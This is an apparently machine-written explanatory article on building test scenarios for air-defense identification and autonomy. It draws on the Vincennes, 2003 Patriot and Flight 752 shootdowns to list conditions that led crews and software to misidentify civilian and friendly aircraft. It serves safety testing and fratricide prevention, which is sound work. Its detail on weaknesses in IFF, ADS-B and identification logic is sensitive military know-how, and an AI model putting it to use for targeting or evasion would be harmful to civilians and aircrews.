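# Representing civilian and friendly aircraft in air-defense autonomy test scenarios

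## How air defenses identify aircraft, and what a test scenario contains

Air defenses find aircraft and missiles that threaten a city, ship or army and destroy them before they arrive. They consist of radars, missile launchers or guns, and computers that link them, with a crew in charge. Examples include Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted missile system, and Aegis, which the US Navy carries on its ships. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states operate air defenses. Crews have little time to respond, since a cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers 100 km in under seven minutes. This is one reason designers have handed so much of the work to software.

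The sky an air defense watches holds not only attackers but also airliners, the defender's own aircraft, private planes, birds and balloons. Air-defense crews shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, British and American jets in 2003 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. An attack on one's own or allied forces is called fratricide or friendly fire. The Pentagon switched to the term "Incorrect Targeting" in December 2026, as Frank reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (2026). Engineers try to catch such errors beforehand by running the air-defense system against a test scenario, which is artificial air traffic in which they know what every object really is. Building or judging a scenario requires some understanding of how an air defense gets from a radar echo to a missile launch.

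### From radar echo to the decision to fire

An airliner is coming in to land in a fictional sector 200 km across. The sector has one airport, which airlines share with an air force, and a missile battery guards it. Sixty civil flights an hour pass through the sector, each for about 15 minutes, so about 15 civil aircraft are inside at any moment.

Software filters out the battery's radar returns from hills and rain and reports what is left as detections. Over the next few seconds, the computer links repeated detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. No person takes part in either step. A track can lapse when the radar misses a few echoes, and it can jump to the wrong aircraft when two fly close together.

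Other sensors pick up the same airliner, and software has to decide which of their reports belong to one object, a process called track correlation. *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes the US Army's newest command system. That system networks Patriot radars, separate surveillance radars and launchers, so correlation matters more there than in a battery working from one radar. The computer compares position, speed, height and any codes. If it fails to match two reports of the airliner, the crew's screen shows two aircraft, and one of them may lack the transponder code that would have identified it.

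The next step is identification, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines as determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile. It uses "combat identification" for a characterization accurate enough to support a decision to fire. The usual labels are friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown. Commanders set the criteria in advance as an identification matrix, a logic tree that leads to a label through questions such as whether the track answers a given interrogation or is inside a given corridor. Either a person or the computer can work through the tree. The U.S. Army (2020) uses "classification" for determining what type of object it is, such as a cruise missile, and a system can get this right but still be wrong about which side the object belongs to.

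The computer then ranks threats by estimating which defended place each object is heading for and when it will arrive, and it proposes a launcher. An airliner landing at a defended airport can look like a threat because it is descending straight toward the airport, and only its identity label keeps it off the top of the list. If it is 100 km out and flying at 800 km/h, dividing distance by speed puts "impact" seven and a half minutes away.

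Crews also need permission to fire. US doctrine separates the authority to prepare an engagement from the authority to carry it out, and a general may delegate the first and keep the second. A standing order called the weapons control status sets the default. Under "weapons free," crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight," they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold," only in self-defense or on a direct order. An airliner labeled "unknown" is therefore in far more danger under "weapons free" than under the other two statuses.

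### What the evidence proves

Most identification problems come from reading too much into missing evidence. The best-known evidence is the reply of a transponder, a radio on the aircraft that answers when a ground station or another aircraft interrogates it. Military users call this exchange identification friend or foe (IFF). Despite its name, IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile.

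Interrogators ask in different modes:

| Mode | Who answers | What the reply carries | What a correct reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military aircraft | Short unencrypted codes for a mission, unit or aircraft | The expected code, which others could copy |
| 3 (civil name: A) | Civil and military aircraft | A four-digit code that a controller assigns | A likely match with a flight under air traffic control |
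| C | Civil and military aircraft | Altitude | Height as measured on board |
| S | Most airliners, many others | A fixed address for the individual aircraft, often a callsign too | A claimed individual identity, with no proof |
| 4 | Older military equipment | An encrypted answer | A friend |
| 5 | Current military equipment | An encrypted answer, sometimes with identity and position | A friend, with more confidence |

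Controllers assign the codes in the unencrypted modes and pilots enter them by hand, as RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* explains, so one mistyped digit is enough to break the match. The encrypted modes give much stronger evidence of identity. According to Asia Times, Mode 4 changed its code once a day, while Mode 5 changes its code every few seconds. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* describes a last-chance Mode 5 interrogation just before firing, which draws a reply even from a transponder in standby.

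No airliner carries Mode 4 or Mode 5, so a missing encrypted reply is normal for all 15 civil aircraft in the sector. A friendly fighter may also fail to answer because its transponder has broken, its code is out of date or its antenna points the wrong way. The defender's interrogator may be at fault too. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for air-defense crews, describes an interrogator that reports results by sound. A correct Mode 4 reply produces the tone for "positive friend". Without one, the device tries Mode 3, and a reply there counts as "possible friend". A wrong reply or none produces short beeps, which mean "unknown", not "hostile". If the gunner hears no tone, the interrogator itself is defective or disconnected. Any scenario that covers IFF should be able to produce all of these outcomes.

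An aircraft with ADS-B broadcasts its identity and satellite-derived position without being interrogated, and anyone with a receiver can read the unencrypted messages. If a message agrees with an independent radar track, it confirms that something is at that position but not that the broadcast identity is true. Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues (2016), in *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security*, surveyed 242 aviation experts and found that a majority wrongly believed that even the most common surveillance technologies authenticate what they send. A missing broadcast is weak evidence of what an aircraft is, because older and smaller aircraft may lack the equipment, military crews may switch it off, and receivers have gaps in coverage.

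Air defenses also use flight plans and air corridors to check whether an aircraft is where the rules would put it, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call procedural identification. An aircraft that keeps to the prescribed route, height, heading and time counts as friendly. One that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Both inferences are weak. An enemy can fly down a friendly corridor, and a harmless aircraft can break the rules, or appear to, because of a thunderstorm, a late departure or a flight plan that never reached the battery. International corridors also stay open to civil aircraft, even an adversary's, until the proper authority closes them and notifies pilots.

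Speed and height can rule out some identifications. For example, nothing moving at 1,500 meters a second is an airliner. They are poor at telling an airliner from a subsonic cruise missile, because both can fly at 800 or 900 km/h, and height distinguishes them only until the airliner descends. A flight profile that is odd for an airliner could come from an emergency descent, a military transport or an error in the altitude data.

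Passive receivers can pick up an aircraft's own radar and match the signal to a library of known types. A good match identifies the radar, and often the aircraft type, but several countries may fly that type, including opposing ones. Detecting no signal shows only that the crew has its radar off or that the receiver missed it. Missing library entries have led forces to attack their own side because, as the Joint Chiefs note, they did not recognize its emitters as friendly.

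Friendly aircraft on a data-link network such as Link 16 report their own position and identity. A report that matches a radar track is some of the strongest evidence available that the aircraft is friendly, but a misaligned radar can cause the system to assign a friend's identity to the aircraft beside it. The network receives no reports from aircraft that lack the equipment or are out of contact, including every civil flight and many small friendly drones.

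Finally, someone can call the aircraft by radio. In US doctrine, an authenticated voice report from a control agency, matched to a radar contact, counts as positive identification. A pilot's answer alone is weaker evidence, but the pilot can strengthen it by doing something visible on radar, such as turning on request. If no one answers, the crew may be hostile, but the call may also be on the wrong frequency, or the pilot may not realize it is for them.

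Crews sometimes apply one aircraft's label to others flying with it, even when they have good evidence only for the first. The Joint Chiefs compare this practice, called "formation assessment", to "guilt by association". If the first label is wrong, crews can mislabel all the aircraft in a formation of four.

### Who decides, and where autonomy begins

In manual engagement, a person picks the target and orders the launch. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer ranks the tracks and recommends a launch, which goes ahead only if an operator agrees. In automatic engagement, the computer launches at any track that meets preset conditions unless an operator stops it. The conditions are the system's engagement doctrine, the rules loaded into it for which tracks it may classify as hostile, recommend or fire at by itself. Testers can check those rules against harmless edge cases, as they would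 with any other software.

The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual describes separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. This matters for testing because, with automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement, a person still decides whether to fire but sees a label that the software chose, and may have only seconds to question it. The Joint Chiefs list friendly fire, the engagement of civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy" as possible results of automatic identification.

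Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An air defense in automatic engagement mode therefore qualifies even when a crew is supervising it. The classification depends on the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a 1980s rule-based system can be autonomous, while a modern neural network that only advises need not be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so testers should check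 which version is in force. Older Army manuals use "autonomous" differently, to describe a unit that fights without contact with its headquarters.

A test of identification needs to examine what happens before launch. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation in the critical functions of air defenses has, in some situations, made human control effectively meaningless. If they are right, evaluators who record only launches will assume the crew provides a safeguard that may not exist. It is safer to record the label on every track, the recommendation and the order to fire as separate results.

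### The parts of a scenario

A test scenario consists of a set of objects, each object's behavior, the data the tested system receives about it, and its true identity. The testers withhold the true identities from the system and its crew.

The US military was building a testbed like this in the early 1980s. Logicon's *An Overview of How the IFFN Evaluation Testbed System will be Used* (1983) describes a central simulation at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, linked to a Patriot simulator with a qualified crew in Texas. Designers first laid out the bases, radars, weather and air corridors, then wrote the aircraft missions in a simple English-like language. The crew would receive simulated sensor data that they could not distinguish from real data. During a run, the test director could lower the probability that an aircraft answered IFF, or degrade its communications. The computers kept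 a "track truth" for every object, and analysts later matched each data-link message with the corresponding truth. In case crews learned the script, the director could swap in alternate aircraft profiles, so that a repeated exercise would look different while testing the same thing.

A very small scenario for the example sector might contain these objects:

| True identity | Behavior | Data the system receives |
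|---|---|---|
| Civil airliner | Descends toward the airport on a published route | Radar track, Mode 3 and C replies, ADS-B; no Mode 5 reply |
| Friendly military transport | Takes off and climbs away | Radar track, valid Mode 5 reply, data-link position |
| Private plane | Flies slowly at 600 meters with no flight plan | Broken radar track, no replies |
| Hostile cruise missile | Flies at 100 meters toward the airport | Late radar track, no replies |

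Scenario designers choose the third column separately from the second. The private plane could fly the same path with a working transponder, which would be a different and much easier test. The third column can also contain errors. The system can receive the wrong altitude for the airliner, or an ADS-B position that is off by several kilometers, while the airliner flies normally.

### Why threats alone cannot reveal the error

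A benign track is the track of anything the system should not engage. When the system classifies one as hostile, or recommends engaging it, that is a false-hostile declaration. The rate is simple:

false-hostile rate = benign tracks declared hostile ÷ all benign tracks

If a scenario contains only threats, the false-hostile rate is undefined because its denominator, the number of non-threat aircraft, is zero. The log will show no false-hostile declarations because none were possible, so reporting the rate as zero would be misleading.

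An engagement doctrine with one crude rule, that any track without a valid Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply is hostile, would score 20 out of 20 in a test against 20 cruise missiles. If the test also included the sector's 15 airliners, the rule would still catch every missile but would declare all 15 airliners hostile. In the missile-only test, a careful system that caught all 20 missiles would get the same score as the crude rule, and one that missed a single missile would rank below it. Developers who tune a system against such tests will drift toward the crude rule.

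A test made up only of airliners is also inadequate, because a system that never calls anything hostile would pass it. Commanders in war trade the risk of missing a threat against the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft. The Joint Chiefs accept that under a heavy attack, commanders may need to use weaker identification, and risk more friendly fire, so that no missile gets through. To measure how a given setting affects both risks, testers need harmless aircraft and threats in the same run, competing for the same radar time and the same few seconds of the crew's attention.

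## Test conditions drawn from the 1988, 2003 and 2020 shootdowns

Accident investigators try to explain one event, and governments often want them to settle who was at fault. A tester can use the investigators' reports to find conditions worth reproducing. This means separating what the aircraft did, what data reached the air defense, what the crew took the data to mean, and the rule or habit that led them to launch based on that belief. Most of the useful test conditions come from mismatches between these.

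A value taken from an incident report is a starting point for a range of tests. Suppose an airliner left 27 minutes late and the air-defense crew could not find it in the airline schedule. A tester might vary the delay, flying the same aircraft on time, 27 minutes late and an hour late, to see where the system's answer changes. The tester also has to write down the right answer beforehand. In this case, lateness alone should never lead the system to classify an airliner as hostile.

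Governments published long accounts of the 1988, 2003 and 2020 shootdowns, and these accounts differ in places on what mattered. The differences are as useful to testers as the agreed facts, because a test can sometimes settle them.

### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation report and comments on it by General George Crist, the commander of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

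The ship's crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and one of their own guns had jammed. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by its military and airlines, and intelligence officers had warned of an unusual assault over the July 4 weekend. An Iranian patrol plane about 60 nautical miles (110 km) away could have been guiding an attacker. Under standing guidance, American crews in the Gulf also labeled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was presumed an enemy from takeoff, before anyone had evidence about it. Crist later ordered a correction to the guidance.

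Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, but the captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft only about four minutes before that decision. He received permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions that fitted a fighter. Once the aircraft was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. A tester who wants to reproduce this time pressure should also measure time from the moment the decision-maker first hears of the track.

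Several things about Iran Air Flight 655 looked odd but had harmless explanations. It left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, an officer had a sailor look up the flight in the airline schedule, and the sailor reported that it was not listed. The room was dark, and the two cities were in different time zones. A test scenario can recreate the scheduling confusion by giving the crew or the software a late airliner and a schedule in the wrong time zone.

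In 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 was 3 or 4 miles off the center line of its 20-mile-wide air corridor, which left it at least 6 miles from the edge. Captain Rogers of the USS Vincennes considered the offset unusual because he had seen airliners keep closer to the middle. Admiral Crowe thought it was a minor point because an attacker might well choose to fly in a corridor, and corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. If Crowe was right, a system should give an aircraft the same label at 0, 4 and 9 miles from the center line, which a tester can check directly.

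The crew gave more weight to a single IFF reply. An operator aimed a separate interrogator at the Bandar Abbas airfield and set its range gate, the band of distances from which it accepts replies, to the same place. The gate would not follow the airliner as it flew away unless the operator moved it by hand. One reply came back in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator announced an F-14. Crist thought it plausible that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by ducting, an atmospheric effect that carries radio signals unusually far, though nobody could verify the source. The Mode 2 reply never came again, and the ship's main radar system received only Mode 3 replies, which airliners send.

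Every device in that sequence may have worked properly, and the error may have been attaching a real aircraft's reply to the wrong track. A tester can therefore recreate the condition without simulating broken equipment, by placing a military aircraft on the ground near a departing airliner and letting through one reply from the military aircraft. Tests could usefully vary the number of these replies and the distance between the two aircraft. A system fails if it lets one unrepeated reply override a steady series of Mode 3 replies.

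The crew also radioed the aircraft and got no answer. Cox counts seven warnings on the military emergency frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was busy talking to controllers. Nobody knows whether the pilot heard any of the warnings.

#### The altitude error

The most puzzling mistake concerned altitude. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Yet in the last half minute a petty officer reported that it was descending and speeding up, and repeated this on the internal circuit at every pause. Three other members of the watch supported the claim, though perhaps not independently. The officer Rogers trusted most on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the climb.

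There are two competing explanations for the mistaken reports that the airliner was descending. Fogarty's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a stressed person who is sure of an attack misperceives data so that it fits that belief. The other explanation is a change of track number. According to Cox, the crew had been following the airliner as track 4474. The Aegis computer then matched it with a track from another American ship, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The airliner was flying at about 360 knots.

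Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the recorded data with witnesses' recollections. Using regression and correlation, it found support for Rogers' own account, in which a second aircraft and a changed track number caused the confusion, and concluded that stress had mattered less than the investigators thought. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the same school, returned to the track-number explanation. This explanation is simpler than the stress explanation because it accounts for a specific wrong answer that fits a specific aircraft, but it does not by itself explain why nobody looked at the console for the right track.

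A test can separate track-number confusion from misperception of the display by testing them in different runs. In one run, the system reassigns the airliner's track number while the crew has little else to do. In another, the number stays the same, but the crew has been warned of an attack and is also fighting a second engagement. Testers need to record which track number the crew asked about, what the console showed at that moment and what people said aloud. Without all three records, they can't tell a mistaken number from a misperceived display.

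#### Whether the altitude mattered

The two reviewing officers disagreed about the effect of the error. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone had settled the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked the ship. He argued similarly that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified track that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist wrote that the report of a rapid descent bore directly on the decision and "may have been pivotal".

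The disagreement affects what a developer should fix. If Crowe was right, the hostile default, the closing course and the short time were enough to produce a launch, so the fault was in the rules and correcting individual facts would have changed little. If Crist was right, better displays and reporting could have saved the airliner. Testers can study the question with other crews by pairing runs that are identical except that the spoken altitude is correct in one and false in the other. If crews fire about equally often in both, the result favors Crowe. Because the crews would know that no missile is real, the comparison between runs would be more reliable than any estimate of how often crews would fire in combat.

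The crew of the Sides, the other American ship, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Their commander, David Carlson, had the ship's missile radar light up the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react. The aircraft did not react, emitted nothing typical of an F-14 and kept climbing, and Carlson judged it to be an airliner. This weakens Crowe's claim that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14, although Carlson was not fighting a gun battle at the time. Carlson assumed that the more advanced Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his judgment. A scenario can also reproduce this failure by including a correct identification that exists somewhere on the network but never reaches the crew about to fire.

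Crowe noted that the Aegis system had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. The ship would have passed a test that compared its radar tracks with the true positions. Crowe still recommended showing on the large shared screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because officers had to check a separate console to find out.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries twice fired on coalition aircraft, killing three people. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both cases and noted that Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the system mistook it for a missile, as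 happened both times.

The first was a British Tornado, the second aircraft in a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the board of inquiry's account in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and destroyed it, killing the pilot and navigator. In Parliament, the British defense minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that the battery had been following its self-defense rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame.

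The Tornado sent no usable IFF reply, probably because of a power failure in the equipment. FlightGlobal (2004), reporting the board's findings, said the equipment appeared to the crew to be working normally. The crew therefore had no reason to warn the controllers or turn away, which makes this condition different from a pilot forgetting to switch on a transponder. Test scenarios will not reproduce it if their scripts have the pilot of the silent aircraft report the fault.

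The battery also could not ask other units to identify the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, parts of its communications equipment were still in transit to the Gulf, and it was operating on its own with newly trained operators. Its software classified tracks partly by flight profile. The board found the criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad, because they covered many types in use worldwide when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent toward the base. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists the board's other contributory factors, including the battery's IFF procedures, its rules of engagement and the routing of the aircraft.

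The American findings differed in emphasis from the British ones but are compatible with them. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the IFF equipment and found that the crew had acted within existing procedures and rules. The combination of findings is worrying. If a crew can follow its rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, a test that scores only compliance with the rules will pass that crew, so the score has to depend on what the target actually was.

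Less is public about the second shootdown. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile struck his aircraft and killed him instantly, The Register (2004) reported. John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the system had classified the aircraft, a Navy F/A-18 fighter, as a ballistic missile. A fighter is much less easily confused with a ballistic missile than with an anti-radiation missile, so test scenarios should cover flight paths well beyond those that an engineer would expect to cause trouble.

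The Defense Science Board counts a third fratricide incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Such a case is difficult for the battery because the friendly aircraft behaves exactly like a hostile one. A scenario could include a friendly aircraft that launches a missile at the defender, where the correct response would be to engage the missile but not the aircraft.

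#### Three shortfalls and a ratio

The board could not always determine exact causes, but it identified three general shortfalls. First, Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode of the time, performed very poorly. The board was hardly surprised, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Second, the major air-defense systems did not share and correlate their tracks as planners assumed, so a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

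In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, far fewer than in a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot batteries deployed, it estimated that their radars had possibly detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could occur.

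Hawley reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units were fratricides, a rate of 18%. That is the share of engagements directed at friendly aircraft, whereas the false-hostile rate divides by all benign tracks. Two aircraft out of 41,000 sorties is about 0.005%.

The 18% also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles that needed engaging, and Patriot had hit them all and shot down the same two aircraft, the share would have fallen to about 2% with no improvement in the system. Such a percentage is of little use without the mix of traffic behind it, so a test report should give both rates and the number of harmless flights per threat.

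The ratio is hard to reproduce. In the example sector, with 60 civil flights an hour, 4,000 flights take almost 67 hours, so a realistic run would have one enemy missile in nearly three days. Runs that long are practical for simulations without a crew but not for crewed tests, where testers will be tempted to send a missile every ten minutes. But a crew that has just seen five missiles will interpret the next strange track differently from a crew that has seen only airliners all night, so some crewed runs should be long and contain no threat.

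#### What earlier tests had shown

According to Hawley, operational tests before 2003 had already shown that Patriot's automatic engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors but had not tested that assumption. In the Tornado case, operators had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley describes a unit culture that prized quick reaction and unquestioning trust in the system, and training that consisted largely of drills.

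In 2006, after the war, the Army tested new Patriot software. Dropped tracks, wrongly correlated tracks, lost network connections and simulated fratricides all occurred too often. Hawley complains that testers still looked mainly at hardware and software and treated crew performance as a secondary matter to be covered with questionnaires. He also found the test crews poorly prepared, which made it difficult to tell whether a failure came from the new software or from weak training. A scenario based on past accidents can reproduce their conditions exactly and still give uninterpretable results if nobody has first measured how well the crew performs in easy conditions.

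### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and put its air defenses on high alert for a response. Airliners kept flying from Tehran's international airport. A Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off at 06:12 local time, and within three minutes a Russian-made Tor-M1, a mobile short-range launcher, fired on it. All 176 people on board died.

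Iran's Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that the launcher's crew had failed to realign it with north after moving it, so every direction on the operator's display was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was to the southeast, toward the airport, but appeared to be to the southwest, toward Iraq. Later accounts, including Iran's final report of 2021, give the error as 105 degrees. Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, notes that the 2020 report gives the airliner's false course as 52 degrees while its map shows 56. Neither discrepancy matters much for a test, since a tester will try many angles anyway.

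The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and tried to report it to a coordination center 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds without an answer, the operator fired, and a second missile followed 30 seconds after the first. The Iranian investigators consider these times accurate to about three seconds. The procedures did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the center. The airliner was on its normal path throughout, and its transponder and ADS-B broadcasts were working.

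The Iranian investigators describe a chain of four links: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized shot. They hold that the launch would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. A test should impose the misalignment and the failed message as conditions, and measure the identification and the shot, which are the responses of the operator and the system. It should also vary whether a lock physically prevents the launcher from firing without approval from above, which the investigators treat as fixed. With the alignment right or wrong, communications working or broken, and the lock present or absent, there are eight combinations, few enough to run each one many times.

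#### The operator or the command

Iran put most of the blame on the operator. According to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021), the civil aviation body said in its summary that a mistake by the air defense operator caused the plane to be identified as hostile. The investigators considered the military's wider conduct outside their scope. This seems inconsistent with the introduction to their factual report, where they had warned that removing the people at fault does not prevent a similar accident if the conditions that led to their mistakes remain.

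In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of Canadian officials and military specialists agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, and found no evidence of a deliberate attack on an airliner. But the team argued that a misalignment of that size should have been obvious to the launcher's immediate command. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that morning on similar routes, eight of them after Iran's missile launch. If the operator had followed the stated procedure for each, the command would have received several reports of aircraft in places where its own picture showed none.

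This part of the Canadian argument is an inference. The team had no access to the launcher, its recorders or its crew, and Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, was seeking reparations. In Iran's version, there was much less opportunity for such reports, because the crew moved the launcher 100 meters at 04:54, introduced the error then, and left the launcher on standby until 06:07. The Canadians found that hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert, and their experts said that so short a move should not normally require realignment. Their doubts seem reasonable, but a tester can use both versions, since they lead to different tests.

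In the Iranian version of the 2020 shootdown, the operator switches on a misaligned launcher and sees the airliner a few minutes later, with no earlier traffic to compare it with. A test of this version covers the operator and the software. In the Canadian version, the launcher's crew has watched airliners leave for hours, all displaced by the same angle. The test must then include the headquarters, to see whether anybody at the launcher or above it notices. A test of the launcher alone will reproduce Iran's account of the accident whatever really happened, because it leaves out the people who could have caught the mistake.

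The Canadian report supports two more test conditions. A wrong compass direction should not have changed the airliner's apparent speed or climb, so the operator may have seen an aircraft coming from the direction of an attack but climbing like a departure, though the team did not know how well that launcher displayed height. The launcher's Russian IFF equipment may also have been unable to interrogate a civil transponder, because the two use different radio bands. In that case, even a working transponder would not have replied.

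The coordination center had approved the airliner's departure about 20 minutes before the operator tried to ask it about the track. Binnie suggests that the center might have recognized the error if the operator's message had arrived. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the network had too little capacity for that night's traffic. If so, breaking the link at random moments makes the test too easy. The link should be most likely to fail when many units are reporting at once, which is also when the operator most needs it.

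The commander of Iran's aerospace forces said that the network had already warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, and that the operator had ten seconds to decide. The recorded time from detection to launch was 45 seconds. An operator who has heard several warnings and seen no missile may be more likely to believe the next warning, or may have stopped believing them. Testers can find out which only if the scenario includes false alarms.

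### The conditions as a list

The table lists test settings based on the three shootdowns. Each range in the last column includes the value from the accident where one exists, and the upper limits are suggestions.

| Condition | Accident | What the system or crew saw | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late departure | Iran Air 655 | No matching flight in the schedule; 27 minutes late | Delay from 0 to 60 minutes; time zone of the schedule |
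| Offset within a corridor | Iran Air 655 | Airliner 3 to 4 miles off the center line | 0 to 12 miles, which crosses the edge at 10 |
| Stray military reply | Iran Air 655 | One Mode 2 reply, credited to the airliner | Number of replies; distance to the real sender |
| Reassigned track number | Iran Air 655 | A descending jet under the airliner's old number | Time from the change to the next query; whether the display announces the change |
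| False spoken altitude | Iran Air 655 | Reports of descent while the consoles showed a climb | True or false report; seconds before the decision |
| Unanswered radio calls | Iran Air 655 | No reply to ten warnings | Frequencies; number of calls; whether the pilot turns |
| Hostile default label | Iran Air 655 | "Unknown assumed enemy" from takeoff | Starting label: unknown or assumed enemy |
| Correct identity held elsewhere | Iran Air 655, Flight 752 | Nothing; another ship or center had the answer | Whether and when the answer arrives |
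| Silent friendly transponder | Tornado | No usable IFF reply; the pilots saw no fault | Share of friendly aircraft that do not answer |
| Missile-like flight path | Tornado, F/A-18 | An aircraft in a missile class | Speed, angle of descent, heading relative to the battery |
| Broken link to headquarters | Tornado, Flight 752 | No outside picture, or no answer to a report | Start and length of the outage; network load |
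| Rare threats | Patriot, 2003 | About 4,000 friendly sorties per enemy missile | Harmless flights per threat, including runs with no threat |
| Misaligned launcher | Flight 752 | An airliner to the southeast appeared in the southwest | 0 to 180 degrees; number of earlier flights seen |
| Earlier false alarms | Flight 752 | Several warnings of cruise missiles | Number of warnings; time since the last one |
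| Time to decide | All | 7 minutes 5 seconds; under 10 seconds; 45 seconds | 5 seconds to 8 minutes, counted also from when the decision maker hears |

Each row needs an ordinary value as well as a bad one. An accident report describes the day things went wrong and gives little information about the days when the same condition did no harm. Airliners left Bandar Abbas late on other days, and several flights left Tehran safely on the morning of the 2020 shootdown. A tester who runs only the bad values will learn that the system fails under them, but not whether it would have failed anyway. The tester can find out by flying the same traffic with and without each condition and comparing the results.

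### Preparing for the last accident

One objection is that these conditions prepare a system only for accidents that have already happened. Developers who know that the test includes a misaligned launcher will add an alignment check and pass, but their system may still fail if an error comes from a source that none of these records contains, such as a small drone or a false satellite-navigation position.

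The history of these cases gives the objection limited support. Hawley's review of the Patriot program's human-factors documents found no mention of the Vincennes shootdown, although specialists had discussed it widely and Patriot worked in similar ways to the ship's Aegis system. The people who prepared Patriot for 2003 ignored that accident and their own test results, rather than overlearning the accident's lessons. Some conditions also recur. A broken link to headquarters was a factor in both 2003 and 2020, and in 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy fighter.

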